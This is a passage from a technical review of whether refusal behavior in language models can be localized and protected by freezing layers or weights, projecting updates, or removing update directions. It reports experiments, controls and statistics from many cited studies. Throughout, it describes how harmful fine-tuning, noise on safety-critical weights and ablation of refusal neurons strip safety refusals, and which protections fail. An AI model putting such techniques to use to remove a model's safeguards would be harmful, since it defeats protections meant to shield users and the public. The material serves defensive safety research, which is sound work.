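After pretraining, the models already had most of their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, though they had no consistent tendency to refuse. Safety training added only 0.026–0.043 at any tested depth. A probe's success on an aligned model is therefore poor evidence that the probe has found something safety training created.

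Refusals may still depend on this older signal, because safety training could teach a model to refuse whenever a detector from pretraining responds. Removing the detector would then end the refusals. Probing the base model can't show whether refusals depend on the detector, but it can show which locating methods most need an ablation. These are the methods that pick out nearly the same region in the base model, since that region may mainly help the model understand requests.

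Lee and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which refusals disappear but the signal remains. They trained probes on six aligned models, fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful examples, and applied the unchanged probes to the fine-tuned models. The models refused almost nothing, but the probes' AUROC was still between 0.750 and 0.995. These figures are somewhat inflated because the probes had been trained on the same prompts. With new prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.824–0.942, compared with 0.813 for word frequencies, so at the low end the activations added very little.

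The probes still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones, but all the scores had shifted. With the original cutoff between harmful and harmless, accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 measurements. If later layers also rely on something like a fixed cutoff, this shift would fit Guo and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning disrupts the steps after recognition. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether later layers rely on such a cutoff.

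Probes can still help find neurons that safety depends on. In one attack, Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations and removed the neurons most strongly associated with harmful prompts. This raised the attack success rate to 81–89% in three models without their defense. Probes can be a good way to choose candidates for ablation, but the ablation is needed to confirm that safety depends on them.

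### Why a successful ablation does not predict successful freezing

Freezing a region may be useless even if the region passes every ablation test. Ablation tests the effect of changing only the region, but fine-tuning with the region frozen changes the rest of the model instead.

A toy model shows how the results can differ. It refuses whenever s − c is positive, where s is a signal to refuse from the located region and c is a signal to answer from the rest of the model.

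| Situation | s | c | s − c | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 | 1 | 2 | Refuses |
| Region removed | 0 | 1 | −1 | Answers |
| Region frozen, rest fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | −1 | Answers |

The ablation shows that refusals depend on the region. Freezing then keeps the region unchanged, but fine-tuning raises c and the refusals disappear anyway. Lee and colleagues' probe results are consistent with this.

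Spreading safety over more neurons doesn't remove the problem. If a second region also supplied a signal of 3, the model would stay safe after the removal of either one, because 3 − 1 is still positive. Fine-tuning would have to raise c above 6 instead of 3, which is harder, but no frozen parameter prevents it. In a real network, one change in a late layer might weaken both signals at once.

Few of the studies on spreading safety have tested this. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude harmful fine-tuning from the attacks they consider, and Ying and colleagues state that they haven't shown robustness to retraining. Gao and colleagues fine-tune their models on ordinary tasks while continuing to train them to refuse, so their results don't show how long the spread-out refusals would last if someone else fine-tuned the finished model without the refusal training.

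Training can easily build refusals outside the located neurons, as Ying and colleagues did with about 600 pairs of prompts. When Wei and colleagues froze their safety weights, fine-tuning still removed most refusals in all but the smallest runs. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

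## Freezing the same number of parameters somewhere else

Wei and colleagues ranked the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat by safety score, froze the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca. The examples were harmless instructions, so the experiment tested whether freezing protects against accidental damage. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful prompts.

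| Weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | ASR after 50 examples | ASR after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

After 50 or 100 examples, freezing almost half of the model made no difference. After ten examples, it lowered the ASR from 53% to 34%, and freezing two-thirds lowered the ASR to 23%. With 100 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of 4–5 percentage points. The steps from 40% to 38% to 34% could therefore be due to chance, but the overall decline is probably real.

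The freezing results include no control that froze randomly chosen weights. This hardly matters at 100 examples, where freezing helped very little, but it matters a lot at ten examples. Deleting about 3% of the weights removed most refusals, yet freezing 10% did almost nothing, and a visible benefit required freezing at least a fifth of the model. A set that large must include many weights that the model also uses for ordinary language, so freezing any other fifth might have helped just as much.

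### Building a matched control

The most exact control matches the located region matrix by matrix. For each weight matrix in each layer, the experimenter counts the located weights and freezes the same number at random positions in that matrix. This matches the total count, the mix of attention and MLP matrices, and the spread over depth. Choosing the same number of weights at random from the whole model matches only the total count.

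If a method ranks weights within rows, the comparison set can also be matched to the located region row by row. In the four-by-four example, the located region had one weight in the first row, one in the second, none in the third and two in the fourth. Nine other sets have the same row counts and include none of the located weights. Freezing any of them would leave a training step of size 0.71–0.75, compared with 0.60 for the located region, so matching the count in every row still doesn't equalize how far the model moves.

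Large regions are harder to match because two large sets of weights inevitably overlap. A random 48% of the weights would contain, on average, 48% of the weights that Wei and colleagues froze at that setting. A control with no overlap would have to take 92% of the weights outside the located region, which leaves little room for a second, different draw. With 67% frozen, the control must include at least half of the located weights. No clean control therefore exists for the settings at which freezing helped most.

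Letting the control include located weights makes little difference when the regions are small. For larger regions, the choice depends on the purpose. The ranking test treats the located region as one more random draw, so the random regions must come from the whole model. Excluding the located weights gives a sharper contrast, but the p-value formula then no longer strictly applies.

Both arms need the same training examples in the same order, the same number of passes and the same optimizer. The experimenter should either fix the learning rate in advance or search for the best one equally thoroughly in each arm. It's also worth comparing the frozen weights before and after training to confirm that they haven't changed.

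Rounding can unintentionally freeze weights. Many models store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring numbers between 0.031 and 0.063 are about 0.00024 apart, so an update of 0.0001 to one of these numbers rounds back to the original value. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, estimates that at a learning rate of 0.0001 this rounding discards typical updates to 35% of the MLP weights in Qwen3-1.7B. These are the largest weights, which SNIP and Wanda tend to select. An arm with "nothing frozen" may therefore already freeze much of the located region, and freezing it explicitly would change less than expected. Aguilar avoids the problem in most runs with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates are preserved on average.

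When a locating method picks out whole layers, the control should consist of whole layers too. All the layers in a typical transformer have matrices of the same shapes, so freezing the same number of layers freezes the same number of parameters.

| Control | What it matches | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights in the same matrices | Count, matrix types, depth | Size and activity of the chosen weights |
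| Random whole layers | Count, matrix types | Depth, and whether the frozen layers are neighbors |
| A band of equal width elsewhere | Count, matrix types, width | Depth of the frozen layers and of the trainable ones |

Randomly chosen layers also overlap substantially with a large band. If the located band has 18 of 32 layers, 18 layers chosen at random will include about ten of them. An 18-layer band at the other end of the model includes only four.

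### Scattered weights are an easy control to beat

Most individual weights have little effect on anything. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, added random noise to 1% of the weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The ASR rose from 15.3% to 59.1% when they chose the weights with their own score, and to 15.6% when they chose them at random. Adding noise to a random 5% raised it to only 16.5%.

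The choice of score matters, as well as the comparison with random selection. SNIP estimates the effect of deleting a weight. Qi, Wu and colleagues estimate the effect of a typical change by multiplying the gradient of a safety rating by the standard deviation of the weights, which stands in for how far fine-tuning is likely to move them. Adding noise to the top 1% of weights raised the ASR to 37.6% when they were ranked by SNIP and to 59.1% when they were ranked by the second score. The effect of a plausible change seems more relevant to protection than the effect of deletion, although this experiment added noise to the weights and didn't freeze them.

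Aguilar compared freezing chosen weights with freezing random ones, in an experiment that aimed to preserve general ability rather than refusal. Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts, then measured its lowest accuracy on three multiple-choice tests that it had done well on before the training. Guessing scores about 0.25 on these tests. Every arm below froze all attention parameters, and all but the first also froze 35.2% of each MLP matrix. The last column gives the location-specific share, calculated with the attention-only arm as the unprotected one.

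| How the additional frozen weights were chosen | Accuracy on old tasks | Location-specific share |
|---|---|---|
| No additional weights | 0.356 | – |
| At random | 0.426 | 0% |
| RIA | 0.429 | 4% |
| Wanda | 0.458 | 31% |
| Drift-value | 0.502 | 52% |
| Fisher | 0.511 | 55% |

RIA is a pruning score that compares each weight with the others in its row and column. Drift-value, which Aguilar introduces, estimates how much a change to a weight would disturb later outputs and ignores the weight's current size. The Fisher score is the average squared gradient of the loss on ordinary text. All the arms learned about 99% of the new facts, so reduced learning can't explain the differences.

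The comparison is well built because the random control froze as many weights in each matrix as the drift-value arm, and each of the nine runs drew a new random set. Drift-value beat random selection in all nine runs. But random selection still produced about half of the gain, and with RIA, which weights were frozen made almost no difference. A researcher who had compared RIA only with the attention-only arm would have seen accuracy rise by 0.073 and could easily have credited the RIA score.

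The share also depends on how much the experimenter freezes. Aguilar repeated the drift-value comparison with other fractions of each MLP matrix.

| MLP weights frozen | Random weights | Drift-value | Location-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.388 | 0.474 | 73% |
| 35% | 0.423 | 0.500 | 53% |
| 50% | 0.471 | 0.518 | 29% |

Across several models, freezing a random fraction of the weights recovered roughly the same fraction of the lost accuracy. The random control is therefore much stronger for a method that protects half of a model than for one that protects a fifth, so experimenters shouldn't compare the shares of accuracy recovered by two methods that freeze different amounts.

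Random selection sometimes ties with selection by drift-value too. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, with half of each MLP matrix frozen, accuracy was 0.448 with random weights and 0.446 with drift-value. Ties were more common when Aguilar froze whole neurons. With 40% of the neurons in Qwen3-1.7B frozen, accuracy was 0.442 for random neurons and 0.448 or 0.464 for two selection rules, differences too small to separate from chance. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.405. But in ordinary bf16, one of the rules beat random neurons by 0.066 with 30% frozen and by 0.042 with 70% frozen. These figures are a guide to what a control can achieve, but they don't estimate its effect on safety, because refusals may behave differently from multiple-choice accuracy.

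### A frozen part can still receive changed inputs

Aguilar's explanation for the ties is that freezing a neuron's weights doesn't freeze what the neuron does. If fine-tuning changes earlier parts of the network, the frozen neuron receives different inputs and produces different outputs.

Aguilar froze 70% of the neurons in a small image classifier, either deliberately chosen or random, and trained the rest to read house numbers. When the trainable neurons could still send signals into the frozen ones, accuracy on the 20 old image classes was 5.6% with chosen neurons frozen and 7.0% with random ones, both close to the 5% expected from guessing. When Aguilar cut those connections before training, accuracy was 57.3% with chosen neurons and 8.7% with random ones. The choice of neurons therefore made a large difference only when the trainable neurons could not send signals into the frozen ones.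 The classifier read about 81% of the house numbers correctly in all four cases.

A transformer doesn't allow such a cut, because every layer adds its output to a shared running total that all later layers take as input. The one exception is freezing every layer from the bottom up to some depth. Nothing trainable comes before these layers, so they process any given text exactly as in the original model. Freezing a band in the middle or at the top doesn't have this effect. A located band at the bottom and an equally wide control at the top therefore differ both in position and in whether the frozen layers still do the same computation.

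Freezing parameters in different places leaves different layers to learn the new data. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) compares equally large LoRA adapters trained in the early, middle or late quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers. One task was a rule that required an action only under certain conditions. Adapters in the late layers chose the right action in 93% of cases, compared with 88% for the middle layers. But the late adapters correctly withheld the action in only 64% of the cases where it didn't apply, compared with 86% for the middle ones. The middle adapters were better than the late ones at withholding the action in all five model families tested.

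On invented facts, models trained only in the late layers answered 52% of direct questions correctly, and models trained only in the early layers answered 32%. The main patterns persisted when Ramnauth and Scassellati gave these arms the same total adapter capacity as an arm that trained all layers. Moving a frozen band may change how well the remaining layers learn the harmful examples, which affects refusals even if neither band is involved in safety.

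### Lower and upper layers after 100 harmful examples

Lee and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison of freezing a located region with freezing a displaced one, using six models. They found the shallowest layer at which restoring the original model's activations brought back at least half of the refusals recovered by restoring them at the last layer. They then froze every layer from the bottom of the network up to about that depth. As a control, they froze the same number of layers from the top. In both conditions, they trained LoRA adapters in the attention matrices of the remaining layers on the same harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF.

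The ranges below cover three runs per arm with 100 harmful examples. "Unsafe" is the share of answers that Llama-Guard labeled unsafe.

| Model | Located layers | Refusals, located frozen | Refusals, control frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, located frozen | Unsafe, control frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1% | 0% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3% | 1–4% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
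| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2% | 6–7% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1% | 0–2% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0% | 2–7% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The refusal rates are all too close to zero to separate the arms, but the Llama-Guard results allow a comparison. At the midpoint of each range, the choice of which parameters to freeze accounted for about 90% or more of the reduction in unsafe answers on five models and about 41% on Qwen. Llama's percentage means little because its total reduction was only five or six points, whereas OLMo-2-13B's was nearly 50 points.

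Lee and colleagues froze Llama up to layer 17, which covered layer 15, the measured depth in the damaged models. Freezing still failed, so incomplete coverage isn't the whole explanation. On OLMo-2-7B and Yi, the measured depth varied between runs, and the frozen band missed it in some of them.

LoRA isn't the explanation either. Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with full fine-tuning, using gradient masks to freeze the layers. Refusals were again 0–1% in both arms. Llama-Guard rated 67–85% of the answers unsafe with the located layers frozen and 96–98% in the control. The control fit its harmful training data much less well, with a final training loss of 0.39–0.42 compared with 0.14–0.16 for the located arm, but this was evidently still enough to bring refusals down to 0–1%.

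Lee and colleagues also tested the "safety layers" published for the layer-freezing method SPPFT. They trained on 100 harmful examples, whereas the original evaluation used poisoned or ordinary instruction data. As a control, they froze an equally wide band of layers higher in the model.

| Model | Published band | Refusals, nothing frozen | Refusals, band frozen | Refusals, control frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
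| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

The published band had no clear advantage on any of the four models. It came closest on Gemma, but the control beat it in one of the three runs. Before fine-tuning, all four models had refused at least 93% of the same kind of prompts. Several layers below each band remained trainable, so the frozen layers received changed inputs, which may be one reason freezing them had so little effect. The floor effect also limits this comparison.

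### When only one or two layers can change

Lee and colleagues then froze all but the last one or two layers. On Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi, training a single layer on 100 harmful examples still reduced refusals to 11% or less. The two OLMo models were more resistant.

| Model and number of trainable layers | Refusals, top layers trainable | Refusals, bottom layers trainable |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, two | 33–50% | 1–27% |
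| OLMo-2-7B, one | 66–73% | 11–70% |
| OLMo-2-13B, two | 71–78% | 1–3% |
| OLMo-2-13B, one | 90–96% | 58–96% |

With two trainable layers in OLMo-2-13B, each arm freezes 38 layers, and 36 of those are frozen in both arms. The gap between 71–78% and 1–3% therefore comes from which two layers remain trainable. It provides little evidence about where refusals are located in the 36 shared layers.

Qwen had the opposite pattern for explicit refusals. It refused 6–13% of harmful prompts when the top two layers were trainable and 14–51% when the bottom two were. But Llama-Guard rated at most 3% of its answers unsafe with the top layers trainable, compared with 41–72% with the bottom layers trainable. Training the top layers seems to have removed the usual wording of refusals without making the model give much harmful help.

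Training the bottom four layers was enough to remove most refusals from all six models. Refusal rates fell to 0–32%, and Llama-Guard classified 50–95% of the answers as unsafe. This is a problem for any protection that covers only middle layers, because the bottom layers can still be trained.

### Dividing the gain at smaller doses

With fewer harmful examples, freezing the located layers did preserve refusals, and the control shows how much of the gain depended on their position. On Llama with five harmful examples, the refusal rates were 0–5% with nothing frozen, 91–96% with the located layers frozen and 16–24% in the control. With the midpoints of these ranges, the location-specific share is

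(0.935 − 0.20) / (0.935 − 0.025) = 0.735 / 0.910 ≈ 81%.

The same calculation for the other models gives very different shares.

| Model and dose | Nothing frozen | Located frozen | Control frozen | Share from midpoints | Lowest and highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% | 81% | 74% to 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B, 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% | 68% | 53% to 85% |
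| Tulu-3-8B, 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% | 100% | 80% to 125% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% | 35% | −6% to 59% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% | 7% | −3% to 16% |

Midpoints are only rough estimates of averages. If the three Tulu runs with the located layers frozen had scored 21%, 22% and 52%, their average would be 32%, not the midpoint of about 37%. The last column allows for this by combining the ends of the ranges in the least and most favorable ways. The shares calculated from the true averages must lie within these limits, but the limits don't account for the uncertainty from using so few runs or only one control band per model.

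On Llama, OLMo-2-7B and Tulu, most of the gain depended on which layers were frozen, even under the least favorable combination. For Qwen, the data are consistent with a location effect anywhere from zero to moderate.

The low shares may partly reflect how the control was built. Yi's located region covers 40 of 48 layers, so a band of the same size at the other end must include 32 of those 40. The low-dose runs had this overlap if they used the same bands as the runs with 100 examples.

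| Model | Located layers that the control also froze | Share from midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 0 of 16 | 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2 of 17 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 18 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16 of 32 | 35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32 of 40 | 7% |

The two models with the most overlap have the lowest shares. Five models can't establish a pattern, especially since the doses differ, but the 7% doesn't show that position is irrelevant in Yi. The two Yi arms in effect compare training the top eight layers with training the bottom eight.

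The high shares are also ambiguous because the located region always starts at the bottom layer and the control always ends at the top one. Freezing the lower layers might preserve refusals well whatever the measured depth is. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* offers some evidence for this.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) tests freezing the bottom layers, a general remedy for forgetting, on Llama-2-7B-Chat trained with ten examples that teach it to take on a new, obedient identity. Attacks then succeeded 99.8% of the time with nothing frozen, 79.6% with the bottom three layers frozen and 1.15% with the bottom six frozen. Six layers are far fewer than the 16–18 that Lee and colleagues froze in models of the same depth. *Spurious Forgetting* did not test freezing six layers elsewhere, and it used a different model and different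 data, so it can't settle the matter. But it suggests that a better control for Llama, OLMo and Tulu would be to freeze fewer layers from the bottom, stopping well short of the measured depth. If that preserved refusals equally well at the same dose, measuring the depth would have no practical benefit over simply freezing the lower layers.

### Mostly harmless training data

A company that fine-tunes models for customers is more likely to receive a large harmless dataset containing a few harmful examples than a purely harmful one. Lee and colleagues simulated this on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 training examples, of which 5, 15 or 35 were harmful. They also measured the loss on unseen examples of the harmless task (lower is better), which was 1.942 for the original model.

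| Harmful examples and layers frozen | Refusals | Unsafe answers | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, none | 0–10% | 78–94% | 1.44–1.53 |
| 5%, located | 74–92% | 8–16% | 1.52–1.56 |
| 5%, control | 2–6% | 80–90% | 1.35–1.37 |
| 15%, none | 0–2% | 82–98% | 1.46–1.49 |
| 15%, located | 8–14% | 42–66% | 1.54 |
| 15%, control | 0–2% | 68–96% | 1.35–1.36 |
| 35%, none | 0–2% | 98–100% | 1.44–1.45 |
| 35%, located | 0–4% | 64–86% | 1.53–1.55 |
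| 35%, control | 0–2% | 88–98% | 1.34–1.36 |

With five harmful examples, freezing the located layers preserved most refusals and the control preserved almost none, so the location-specific share is about 100%. None of the fine-tuned models refused any of the safe prompts in XSTest, so indiscriminate refusal does not explain the result. The gain shrank to about ten points with 15 harmful examples and nearly disappeared with 35. Lee and colleagues reasonably conclude that the freeze can protect against slight, accidental contamination of a customer's data, but not against someone who chooses how many harmful examples to include.

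The arms also differ in how much they learned. At 5% harmful data, the task loss fell by about 0.46 with nothing frozen, 0.40 with the located layers frozen, and 0.58 in the control, where the upper layers were frozen. The control has as many trainable parameters as the located arm but learned more, so some of its loss of refusals might come from fitting the new data more closely.

Slower learning can't be the whole reason for the difference. In the located arm, the task loss was almost the same at all three fractions, but refusals fell from 74–92% to at most 4%. In the full fine-tuning experiment, the control also lost its refusals despite learning its training data less well. Still, slower learning could help preserve refusals when there are only five harmful examples. Lee and colleagues could test this by saving checkpoints of the control during training and choosing one with a task loss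 of about 1.54, the same as in the located arm. If part of the final gap of nearly 80 points in refusals remained at that checkpoint, that part couldn't be due to how well the models had learned the task.

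## Separating the choice of region from the size of the weight change

Freezing an equally wide band of layers elsewhere equalizes the number of frozen parameters, but the two models can still end up at different distances from the original. In Lee and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the distances were similar. Relative to unrestricted training, the average trainable matrix changed 1.09–1.25 times as much with the located layers frozen and 1.14–1.28 times as much in the control, so a smaller change can't explain why the model with the located layers frozen gave fewer unsafe answers. Projections are harder to judge because they discard part of the update, which almost always makes it smaller.

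Multiplying the whole update by 0.1 would probably restore most refusals, whatever directions it contained, but would also undo most of what the model learned. A projection that discards 90% of an update can therefore seem well targeted even if its directions have nothing to do with safety.

### Shrinking the update by the same amount

Norm-matched shrinkage tests this explanation. Let D be the update to one matrix and CD the part that the projection leaves. The control replaces D with

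(‖CD‖ / ‖D‖) · D,

where ‖D‖ is the size of D, the square root of its summed squares. The result is as large as CD but has the same direction as D.

Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and the projection keeps changes to the first output and deletes changes to the second.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update D | 1.8, 2.4 | 3.2, 2.4 | 5 |
| Projection CD | 1.8, 2.4 | 0, 0 | 3 |
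| Shrinkage, 0.6 · D | 1.08, 1.44 | 1.92, 1.44 | 3 |

Shrinkage removes 40% of the damage whether the changes to output 1 or output 2 cause it. The projection removes all of the damage if the changes to output 2 cause it, and none if the changes to output 1 do. An experimenter who compares the projection only with the full update would see an improvement when the changes to output 2 cause the damage, and might well credit the choice of directions. Comparing the projection with shrinkage shows whether that choice removed more damage than simply making the whole update smaller.

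Lee and colleagues compute the ratio separately for every matrix, so their control distributes its cuts across the layers the same way the projection does. If the projection nearly erased the update in the middle layers and left the updates in the other layers intact, the control would do the same. The control therefore tests the choice of directions within each matrix, but not the choice of matrices. Scaling the whole model's update by a single factor would test both at once.

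Rescaling a finished update is a poor control for protections that act during training, because training adapts to the restriction. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026), which studies models that learn from their own judgments, uses a better design. It records the size of every step in the protected run, then repeats the training without the protection and scales each step to the recorded size. It scales the step that the Adam optimizer produces, not the gradient, which matters because Adam cancels most of any uniform scaling of the gradient. Another control projects each step onto random directions and scales the result to the same recorded size.

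Some protections also train on safety examples, so their controls need the same examples. *ASCENT* (2026) gives its two controls the same harmful samples, the same safety judge and the same limit on the size of the change in each block of the model. Both controls were substantially safer than ordinary fine-tuning, and the full method was safer still. If ordinary fine-tuning had been the only comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the new method.

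### A projection test on Llama-3.1-8B

Lee and colleagues used norm-matched shrinkage to test a projection modeled on Safe LoRA. The projection also starts from the alignment difference V but scales it differently, with C = VVᵀ/σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value of V. C preserves the direction in which alignment changed the matrix most and shrinks every other direction, with more shrinkage where alignment changed the matrix less.

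They fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples in two ordinary ways, using LoRA adapters either in all seven matrices of each layer for five passes or only in the attention matrices for three passes. Both reduced refusals to zero. The table shows how many refusals returned after different treatments of the update, with ranges over three seeds. The sizes are ranges over all the fine-tunes in the study.

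| Treatment of the update | Size left | Refusals, all matrices trained | Refusals, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection of the less similar matrices (threshold 0.7) | 17–31% | 52–80% | 6–12% |
| Projection of every matrix | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% |
| Norm-matched shrinkage | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% |
| Random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% |

Shrinkage alone restored a large part of the refusals, so much of projection's benefit comes from reducing the size of the weight change, not from the choice of region. Projection still did better on both fine-tunes. At the midpoints of the ranges, shrinkage doesn't explain about 32% of projection's gain when all matrices were trained and 44% when only attention was trained. The least and most favorable combinations of the ranges' endpoints put the first share between 11% and 50% and the second between 13% and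 70%. Against harmful fine-tunes designed to evade repair, projection and shrinkage did equally well.

The projection restored refusals only when it discarded most of the update. A milder version, with a threshold of 0.5, left 28–79% of the update's size and restored at most 4% of refusals on these two fine-tunes. On the attention-only fine-tune, even the stronger version, which left 17–31%, restored no more than 12%. These training sets contained only harmful examples, so the test can't show how much of what a model learned from a useful task would remain after such a cut.

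The random subspace had the same number of dimensions as the alignment subspace, but it left an update several times as large as the alignment projection did, because that projection shrinks most of the directions it keeps. The larger update could account for all of the random subspace's poor results.

### Equal size does not mean equal effect

An advantage over shrinkage doesn't prove that the alignment directions are special either. Shrinkage leaves the update pointing exactly along D, whereas projection changes its direction. In the small example, both methods leave an update of size 3, but only 1.8 of the projected update lies along D. In general, an exact projection that reduces the update to a fraction r of its original size leaves only r² of that original size along D. With r = 0.1, projection leaves 1% along D, compared with 10% for shrinkage.

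If the damage depends mainly on how far the model moves along D, then almost any subspace, even a random one, would beat shrinkage at equal size. The order of the results fits this explanation, since refusals rose as the movement left along D fell. Assuming the random arm used an exact projection, its leftover of about 44% means it left roughly 19% along D. Shrinkage left 8–17%, and the alignment projection left less. A random subspace small enough to leave 8–17% of the size would show whether the alignment directions add anything.

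Two updates of the same size can also change a layer's outputs by very different amounts, depending on which inputs they act on. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) measured this for a method that rescales the singular values of a finished LoRA update. One control multiplied the original update by a single number to match the size of the rescaled update. The method beat this control by 1.44 points on the target task (95% interval 0.35 to 2.44), but the control's functional energy, a measure of how strongly the update acts, was typically 2.88 times the method's. A second control matched the functional energy instead, and the difference on the target task became −0.62 points, with an interval that included zero.

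That study concerns task performance, not refusals, but the same thing could have happened in the projection test on Llama if the shrunken updates changed the model's activations more than the projected ones did. Experimenters could check by running both versions on ordinary text and comparing how much each changes the layers' outputs.

### Removing the update's largest directions

Lee and colleagues also tried a repair that doesn't use the alignment difference. They applied a singular value decomposition to each update and removed the two largest directions. On four models with attention-only fine-tuning, this brought refusals back to 76–100% in every run where the fine-tuning had removed them. Removing two random directions never brought refusals above 26%.

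The random control is again not a fair match, as the paper acknowledges, because removing two random patterns shrinks the update much less than removing the two largest. On Llama after 100 harmful examples, the two largest of the update's 16 patterns held about 69% of its squared size, while two picked at random would hold 12.5% on average. Removing the two largest leaves an update with 56% of its original size, and removing two random ones leaves 94%.

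The projection test helps to fill this gap. On the same kind of fine-tune, shrinking the whole update to 8–17% of its size restored only 28–70% of refusals. Removing the update's two largest patterns restored at least 76%, even though more than half of the update's size remained. The reduction in size is therefore unlikely to explain the restored refusals, and the damage in these runs probably lay mostly in a few directions. But those directions come from the harmful update, and the original model may produce its refusals in quite different directions.

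The size of the update still seems to matter when training runs longer. Lee and colleagues trained adapters in all seven matrices for up to eight passes and removed the two largest patterns each time. The third column below is estimated from their averages for update size and the share held by the top two patterns.

| Passes over the data | Size of the update | Approximate size after removal | Refusals after removal |
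|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.14 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.323 | 0.22 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.465 | 0.30 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.614 | 0.39 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.697 | 0.44 | 34% |

The top two patterns held 50–61% of the weight change's squared size throughout, so the repair removed a similar share each time. The remainder tripled in size, and refusals fell as it grew. Its content may also have changed over the eight passes, so the table can't isolate the effect of size.

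Restoring refusals can appear to do almost no harm to the useful task on one measure and much more on another. In nine fine-tunes with 5%, 15% or 35% harmful data, Lee and colleagues removed the fewest patterns needed to restore at least 80% of the original refusals. The models kept 98% of their improvement in predicting reference answers but only 28% of their improvement in ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of generated answers with the references.

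### Whether alignment directions are specific to safety

Ponkshe and colleagues built two controls that leave updates of the same size. They projected fine-tuning updates onto the leading singular directions of the alignment difference and compared the result with each control. The "random-K" control uses the same number of singular directions from the same difference, chosen without regard to rank. The "random" control takes its directions from a matrix of random numbers.

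To measure how much of an update each subspace holds, they define the energy-kept ratio:

E = ‖PₖΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

where Δ is the fine-tuning update and Pₖ is the projection onto k directions. If harmful updates concentrated in the alignment subspace, E would be higher there than in a random subspace. It wasn't. For all three kinds of subspace, E rose in a straight line with the share of directions kept, and it did so whether the training data were useful or harmful. Keeping half of the directions always kept about half of the squared size, which is 71% of the size itself.

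Because the weight changes are equal in size, differences in behavior are much easier to attribute to the choice of region. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. A judge model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the results of keeping half of the directions. Arrows go from the original aligned model to the ordinary fine-tuned one.

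| Model | Math accuracy | Alignment half | Random halves | Harmfulness | Alignment half | Random halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09–2.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.22–0.23 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34–3.37 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74–1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62–1.66 |
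| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74–0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48–1.53 |

The alignment directions preserved more of the math gain than random ones on every model, and also more of the harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on behavior, whether good or bad. This is a problem for methods like Safe LoRA, which keep the part of the update that agrees with the alignment difference, because that part was more harmful at equal size.

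They describe the effect on usefulness and harm as equal, which doesn't quite match the results. On Llama-2-7B, the alignment half kept 52% of the added harm, compared with 21–25% for the random halves. It also kept 60% of the math gain, compared with 50% for the random halves. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the two outcomes have different scales. But if the leading directions account for a disproportionate share of the harm, removing them from an update should help.

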